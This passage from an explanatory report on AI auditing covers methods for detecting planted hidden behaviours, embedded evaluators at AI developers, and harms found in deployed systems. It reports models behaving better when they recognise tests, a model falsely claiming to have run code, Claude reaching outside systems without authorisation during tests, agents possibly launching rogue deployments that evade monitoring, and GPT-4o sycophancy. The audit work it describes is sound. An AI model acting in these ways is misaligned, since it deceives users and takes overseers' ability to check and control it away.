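The score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. If it reaches 60 after training 5% of the numbers and 80 after training all of them, R is 60/80, or 0.75. The auditor compares this with R for a similar model, or for a behaviour the model probably doesn't have. The comparison is useful only if the share of numbers trained is large enough for one model to learn the behaviour but too small for both to learn it, which was usually between 3% and 25%.

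The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models that had passed the screening from the original Qwen, using examples that were only related to the planted behaviours. It also worked on a natural behaviour that ordinary test prompts did not reveal, which is that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the numbers trained, R was 0.64 for that behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs.

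An auditor has to suspect a behaviour before using this method, because the method needs examples of that behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses real problems, and they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. They suggest that developers could offer it through a fine-tuning API, without releasing the weights.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train a model to report what it has learned. They fine-tuned almost 600 copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained one small LoRA add-on that makes any of the copies describe its own. In their comparison, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of audits with this add-on, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. AuditBench's own figure for text completion, a black-box tool, is 58.0%, so the add-on's lead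 over black-box tools may be very small.

The add-on can also reveal a model's behaviours without revealing their cause. On a reconstruction of the model from the human contest, it revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours, and only 2 were revealed without the add-on. But the model's output never mentioned the cause, which was its aim of getting high scores from its reward model.

### When a model recognises a test

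Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can behave differently when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of real tasks, but recognises 75% of tests and always behaves well in those. Auditors will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. More tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise, but won't bring it closer to 4%.

If a model can tell it is being tested, its outputs may not show how it behaves in practice. A harmful answer is still good evidence of a problem, but a lack of harmful answers may only mean that the model recognised the test. According to Charnock and colleagues, the external evaluator Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception.

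Auditors with only black-box access can make their tests look more like ordinary work, but they can't be sure the model doesn't recognise them as tests. A model that recognises a test sometimes, but not always, mentions it in its full chain of thought. With white-box access, auditors can suppress the activation patterns linked to recognising a test and see whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They should also try a random change of the same size, because altering activations can itself make a model misbehave. Outside-the-box access to records of real use lets auditors study behaviour without artificial tests.

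### Leaks, theft and staff time

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that activations and gradients may help someone reconstruct parts of it. A version of the model without safety training could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

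Most of the proposed safeguards keep the weights on the developer's computers. Evaluators can run their analyses through a special API, or write and test them on a mock model before the developer runs them on the real one. For the most sensitive material, they can work in a secure room at the company. Accounts that expire, logs of every action and non-disclosure agreements reduce the remaining risk.

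Casper and colleagues point to nuclear inspection as a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit facilities in person. They also argue that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. That argument is reasonable for know-how, but adding auditors still increases the number of people who could leak information.

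Giving evaluators access also takes staff time, because someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visits, often just before a release. A single contact person and standard terms would help, but evaluators need knowledgeable staff most when those staff are busiest. Some technical solutions are also still awkward to use. One kind of secure computing system, for example, requires everyone involved to be online at the same time.

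Charnock and colleagues conclude that leading developers could offer AL2 today. This seems reasonable, because developers have already sometimes given outsiders log-probabilities and fine-tuning access. Their paper isn't independent support for Casper and colleagues' position, since Casper is an author of both. The evidence for requiring AL3 in every audit is weaker, given how little the white-box tools added in AuditBench. The scheme may give access to training data too low a priority, because auditors get a detailed breakdown of the data only at AL3.

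### Matching access to the question

The table lists the least access that could give a useful answer to each question.

| Audit question | Minimum access | What would make the answer stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product give harmful answers to ordinary requests? | Black-box, to the version customers use | Records of real use |
| Do the safeguards work, or does the model refuse by itself? | Black-box, with filters that auditors can switch off | Direct access to the filters |
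| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Black-box, to a version without safety training | Fine-tuning |
| Could the model be hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning on correct answers | Results from similar models known to be normal |
| Does it have a particular unwanted behaviour that tests don't show? | Fine-tuning with control over how much of the model changes | A comparison model without the behaviour |
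| Does it have a hidden behaviour that nobody suspects? | Black-box, with control of the raw text | Training data, then weights |
| Does it behave well only because it recognises the test? | Activations, with the ability to change them | Records of real use |
| Did the test questions appear in the training data? | A way to search the training data | The full dataset |
| Are the developer's published test results accurate? | Full internal reports, test settings and the exact model version | Time to repeat the tests |

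## Auditing from inside the developer

An auditor with a model's weights can examine the model closely and still not know how the developer uses it internally. In 2026 several developers began letting outsiders investigate this, including embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

### What tests of a finished model miss

External evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such testing is not enough. Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and some of the worst harm could happen then, for example if a model interfered with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. And models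 may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* divides the question into means, motive and opportunity. Testing the models helps assess means and motive, but opportunity depends on each company's safeguards, which METR had to learn about from the companies. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

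Safeguards can also have faults that only someone inside can find. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

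A developer's own checks may be incomplete too. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic had found the incidents through an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed the omission itself in August, but only because it was assembling material for METR, an outside organisation. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

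### Starting from a claim

A developer has far more documents than a visiting evaluator can read, and a claim-based audit narrows the search. The developer states what it believes about a risk. The evaluator then works out which evidence would support or refute that claim, requests it, checks it and reports the remaining doubt.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) suits this approach because its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) argues from eight numbered claims. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not noticed. Four narrower claims support it. The right-hand column of the table gives examples of what an evaluator could request.

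| Anthropic's supporting claim | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely | Records of problems in earlier models that Anthropic discovered late |
| Experiments with deliberately harmful training suggest that it is somewhat unlikely | Full results, including experiments that did not fit the conclusion |
| The training of these particular models was somewhat unlikely to produce it | Training tasks, and examples of answers that received high rewards |
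| Anthropic's alignment assessment makes it unlikely | Test transcripts, and any signs that the model recognised the tests |

An outsider with an API could partly repeat the tests behind the last claim. The other three depend on records that only Anthropic has.

### One claim worked through

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. This claim would be weaker if tests showed that the model can do a researcher's job, if staff reported that it already does, or if research were moving unusually fast.

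Anthropic had evidence of all three kinds, most of it unpublished. In its updated review of the report, METR lists internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model. METR received some of this material through earlier work with the company.

The survey was weak evidence. In its original review, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that a reader of the published summary could hardly have found.

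Suppose 20 researchers answer a survey and none of them thinks the model could replace a colleague. If they are a random sample, up to about 14% of all the researchers (1 − 0.05^(1/20)) could still think it could, at 95% confidence. If one of the 20 left the question blank, the limit rises only to about 15%. The blank could still matter, because the person who left it might be the only one whose work the model could take over.

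METR also objected to an omission in the argument that better survey data would not have fixed. Anthropic had considered full automation, but not the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced any researcher, which could also be dangerous.

METR concluded that it would probably have rejected the claim if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the claim because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not carry out R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

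METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It asked readers to rely on the original. Publishing both lets readers see what Anthropic got wrong at first, which they couldn't see from a corrected review alone.

By August the claim had changed, and Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in an unpublished version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the unpublished version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

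METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Testing the public version of Claude would not have revealed how uncertain Anthropic was about whether they had crossed it.

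### The arrangements of 2026

METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report under much tighter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they saw only the internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

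In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms for METR. It compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Six of them received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't block publication. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) treats this as the main news. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

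In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. Apollo's team will examine whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can elicit it, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower project to check how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on rewarded tasks.

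| Arrangement | Access | Time | Control over publication | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Most capable internal models, full chains of thought, non-public information | 16 February to 16 March | No company approval of the public report, but each could leave silently before releasing its information | Its own non-public information |
| METR's review of the misalignment section | Internal version of the Risk Report only | A light review, published 20 October | Anthropic could veto it | Anything |
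| METR's assessment of research speed, with its review of the R&D section | Private Risk Report, internal data, staff interviews | 12 August to 29 October | METR controlled its conclusions | Any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Close to an employee's, for six people | From October | No veto | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed rules, for six people | Four months | Apollo publishes, but OpenAI can request a delay | Confidential information |
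| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests, on site | Six weeks | Transluce publishes, but OpenAI can request a delay | Confidential information |

A right to publish is less useful if the evaluator can't describe the conditions it worked under. Apollo Research therefore insisted on being able to explain these conditions and their limits publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency". METR has a similar right at Anthropic. It can disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed.

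OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on scope, security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The protocols on conflicts include cooling-off periods, and METR's work at Anthropic shows why these are useful. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

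### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most informative audit of this kind so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. It assesses how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the speedup comes from AI.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the audit for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. According to METR's own list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they also saw measurements from different stages of training and forecasts of a future model's results. Anthropic could refuse individual requests but was more open than METR expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the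 chance. It took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis | Recent rate of progress, compared with the earlier rate |
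|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choices such as which models to include. Brinsa notes that changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration. The public figures therefore make a doubling plausible but can't establish it, and METR's confidence rests partly on other evidence.

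The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate of progress has doubled and the effects of the causes add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

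The interviews show why this share is hard to estimate. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. That seems right, because an experiment that is quick to write may still have to wait for a training run.

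### The evidence readers cannot see

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The version below groups the main items, based on second-hand accounts of the assessment.

| Subject | What readers get | What METR saw but could not describe |
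|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | AECI results, including unreleased models, and alternative analyses | Key intermediate measures |
| Better training methods | The conclusion that growth in computation does not explain the acceleration | Estimates of algorithmic progress, or how much more a given amount of computation achieves |
| Limits on further acceleration | The judgement that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself | Details of the bottlenecks |
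| What comes next | Researchers' reports of "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon | Forecasts for future models |

The redacted evidence bears directly on the most important question, whether progress will keep accelerating. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't tell how likely it is that another expert who saw it would disagree with METR.

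For now, they have to decide how far to trust METR. It has been open about its conflicts of interest and about how it could be wrong. Its finding was also less comfortable than Anthropic's public statement in August, so a wish to please the company doesn't obviously explain it. But the finding fits the argument Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September that the industry should slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, so it is weaker evidence of METR's independence than an unwelcome result would have been.

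Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The concern about acceleration is serious, because someone who worries about the pace of AI should not want the most effective training methods published. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't separate the two motives.

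An evaluator can help by reading both the full and redacted versions of a developer's report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR had both versions of an earlier Anthropic report, which claimed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR could therefore compare what the public would read with what Anthropic knew. It did not make this comparison for the February 2026 report, and did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold its internal evidence.

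In its October terms, Anthropic promises only narrow redactions. The November assessment began two months before Anthropic announced those terms, so its heavy redactions may not be typical of later reports. METR's next few reports should show how narrow the redactions are in practice.

### Scope and goodwill

Critics of OpenAI's programme object mainly to its scope. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and their projects but says the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting a different commitment, the pledge companies made in the White House Accord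 to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

A limited scope helps because Transluce can probably learn more in six weeks about one set of tests than about the whole company, and because a fixed question makes it harder to drift towards whatever is easiest to examine. The danger is that the company chooses the questions. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so the cancellation is not evidence of a bad result, but nobody outside Anthropic has verified the split.

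METR acknowledges that it depends on the companies' goodwill. In the February–March pilot, it let companies withdraw without disclosing that they had taken part, because it needed good working relationships with them. The four named companies stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and withdrawn. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though it stands by its conclusions. By November it was willing to criticise Anthropic's redactions in public, though it noted that this could affect its future access to companies.

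Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. It presents embedded evaluators as a way to be publicly accountable without publishing everything, and argues that the evaluators need expertise and should have no equity in the company they evaluate. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Most of METR's November findings can't be repeated because they depend on records and interviews at one company over eleven weeks.

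A second evaluator with the same access could check whether METR had read the redacted evidence correctly. Mowshowitz goes further and wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic to see the full report. Congress would have to keep the details secret from competitors, and its staff would need enough expertise to judge evidence that METR and Anthropic's own researchers find hard to interpret.

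## Finding harms in deployed systems

An evaluator who works for a developer can study how the company trains, tests and monitors a model. But the hospital or city that used the model usually holds any record of what happened to a patient or benefit claimant after someone acted on the model's output.

### Records that connect an output to a person

| Record | What goes wrong without it | Who usually holds it |
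|---|---|---|
| Who the system affected | Nobody can compare groups, or contact people after finding a fault | Deployer |
| Inputs and outputs | Nobody can tell bad data from a bad model | Deployer, sometimes the model developer |
| The decision someone took | A warning that staff ignored looks the same as one they followed | Deployer |
| The later outcome | A wrong output that nobody noticed counts as a success | Often another organisation, or only the person affected |
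| Complaints and appeals | Investigators don't know where to look first | Support staff, regulators, courts |
| The version running at the time | Last month's fault looks like a fault in today's model | Deployer and model developer |

Complaint records and routing logs are much more useful when they share a case number. Suppose a customer reports a stolen card on a Friday evening, and the service desk's model correctly sends the message to the cards team. The team doesn't work weekends, and by Monday the thief has emptied the account. The routing log shows a correct answer, so the company will learn that such messages need a faster route only if it can connect the customer's complaint to that log entry.

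### A health algorithm that predicted costs

An output can be accurate by the developer's measure and still do harm. In a well-known example, US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care. Places are limited, so they should go to the people who need the most help. The algorithm ranked patients by their predicted medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

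In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues obtained one academic hospital's records, including each patient's score, diagnoses, test results and costs. They compared about 6,100 Black patients with 43,500 white ones. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) attributes the gap to unequal access to care, which means that white patients get more treatment, and so cost more, than equally sick minority patients.

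*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) reports that the health care algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Comparing its predictions with patients' actual costs would therefore have revealed no racial bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also had records of how ill the patients were.

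They estimated that removing the bias would raise Black patients' share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. As *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out, these results come from one algorithm at one hospital and may not apply elsewhere.

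Hospitals may not need a huge dataset to check for this problem. The 2025 paper used the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to test a method for choosing the least biased outcome to predict. But a hospital must already have recorded a better outcome to predict than cost.

Records of outcomes are the hardest to get because outcomes may appear months later and at another organisation. Acting on a model's output can also change the outcome. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients will develop a disease, and 30 of them would do so without treatment. If doctors act on the warnings and prevent 10 cases, the records show only 20, so the model appears to have been right 20% of the time instead of 30%.

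### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

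Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, while the company's information sheet listed 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the 6,971 stays with an alert, or about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time. The other alerts were false or gave doctors little useful information.

The gap between Epic's figures and the hospital's came mainly from the definition of the outcome. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by detecting signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition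 wasn't clinically meaningful.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version performed better in all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

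The model still raises many false alarms because sepsis is uncommon. At Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. With a threshold low enough to catch 60% of these cases, the model correctly flags about 25 visits and wrongly flags about 163, so only 13% of flagged visits involve sepsis. At the other systems, the figure was 20% to 26%.

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare needed one of 37. A hospital that copies another's threshold could miss many more patients or get far more alerts than it expects. The analysis left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

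Anyone reading a sepsis model's score needs to know whether it was calculated per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 for the new version of one model when it counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when it counted every prediction. By the second measure, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one.

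Even the 2026 outcome records miss patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, because Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which could make the model look more accurate than it is. This effect was probably small, since the sepsis rate did not change after the new version arrived. The study did not measure whether the model saves lives.

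By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version of the model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original despite the result published in 2021.

### Welfare investigations in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model built by the consultancy Accenture to help decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations and scored about 30,000 people, according to PS News (2023).

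A city that investigates only people it suspects of fraud can't learn how much fraud it misses among everyone else, and a model trained on its records may repeat officials' suspicions. Investigating a small random sample would help, but it would also put innocent people through an investigation.

Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. Outside auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results, according to an account on the Rainforest Journalism Fund website. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED then obtained the model and its training data. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how they used freedom-of-information law and also received some key information that officials sent by accident.

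The files let the reporters rebuild the system and test how it worked. They found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell told them it was essentially "random guessing", according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). But the reporters couldn't learn from the files how an investigation affected someone's life, so they worked with a local newspaper to find people the model had flagged.

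Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city found bias in early tests, revised the model and then tested it on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the project. The model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives an end date of September 2023 but no start date, which makes it harder for applicants to work out whether the model assessed their case.

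Amsterdam later released several versions of the model, and data on its results for real applicants, in response to a records request. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* used this material in a 2025 investigation, which the Pulitzer Center has republished. The disclosure was more useful than the final model alone would have been, because outsiders could examine how the revisions had worked in practice. The pilot also limited the harm, because the city checked real cases for bias before relying on the model.

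### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch.

| Source of evidence | What it showed |
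|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI launched the update because it gave more weight to users' reactions in the trial than to testers' doubts. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the trial partly measured approval that the training had encouraged. Neither the ratings nor the trial could show whether the model's advice helped users.

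Small trials also tend to miss rare harms. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. An update that seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them would harm 50,000 people, but a trial with 20,000 users would include only about two of those people.

By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong with its GPT-4o update. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about a day. The update had reached all GPT-4o users within two days, so its effects were far easier to notice than those of the bug that first affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

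OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when users' ratings are good. It also planned to give expert testers' views more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. Nearly all of these sensible changes concern the period before release, and none involves checking what happened to people who acted on the model's advice.

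Journalists supplied some of that information. A *New York Times* article about chatbot conversations that had sent people into a spiral prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode. Such cases show that serious harm may be happening, but they don't show how often it happens.

### Analysing conversations in bulk

Developers can look for patterns in millions of conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024) has a language model summarise each conversation and leave out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

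In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a similar approach to look for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000, though more often on personal subjects such as relationships. Users rated conversations with greater potential for harm more highly than others, but tended to rate them poorly when they appeared to have acted on Claude's advice. This supports the view that immediate ratings can miss harm that becomes clear from later evidence.

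The study measured the potential for harm because the conversations rarely show what people did afterwards. For example, a user who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

The privacy protection also hides rare problems. If analysts see only groups of at least 100 people, and a new kind of harm appears in one in 100,000 conversations, a sample of a million conversations contains about 10 examples, too few for analysts to see. A developer can instead use a classifier to search for a particular harm, but when the harm is rare, most flagged conversations can be harmless. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, only about 8% of flagged conversations are harmful.

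Outsiders usually can't repeat these studies, because developers disclose little about how people use their models. The developer therefore decides which questions to study and which results to publish.

### Medicare's AI pilot

In 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in the pilot's first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over late decisions, apparently wrong denials and a website that wasn't ready. The administrators did not announce these demands.

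In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. These may not all be AI errors, because a system may deliberately leave doubtful cases to people. But they show how much the result depended on human review, which matters because the companies earn part of their pay from savings on denials. Learning whether patients were harmed would require linking these decisions to medical records.

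| Case | What investigators had | Outcomes they could see |
|---|---|---|
| Health costs, 2019 | Scores and patient records from one hospital | Illness and costs |
| Epic sepsis model, 2021 | Scores and patient records from one hospital | Sepsis, by clinical criteria |
| Rotterdam, 2023 | The model and its training data | Results of past investigations, and interviews |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI's own training details, tests and user feedback | Users' reactions |
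| Amsterdam, 2025 | Several model versions and data on real applicants | How the pilot treated applicants |
| WISeR, 2026 | Government records | Approvals after human review |

The two hospital investigations found faults without the models' weights because they could compare scores with patients' health. In Rotterdam, investigators had the model, so they could test how personal traits affected a score. A deployer that holds outcome records can therefore find many harms without the developer's help, although it usually can't fix them alone.

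### How reports of harm reach someone who can act

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, mostly from the news, and groups reports about the same event. It is useful for learning what has gone wrong. It can't show which product is safest, because journalists cover famous companies more closely and nobody knows how many uses the reports are drawn from. News stories also rarely identify the model version.

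A flaw report can reach a developer before anyone suffers harm. In 2023 researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reproduce personal details from its training data. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard flaw reports that identify the system and version and explain how to reproduce the problem. It also calls for a shared centre to pass reports on, because a flaw in one company's model often affects others.

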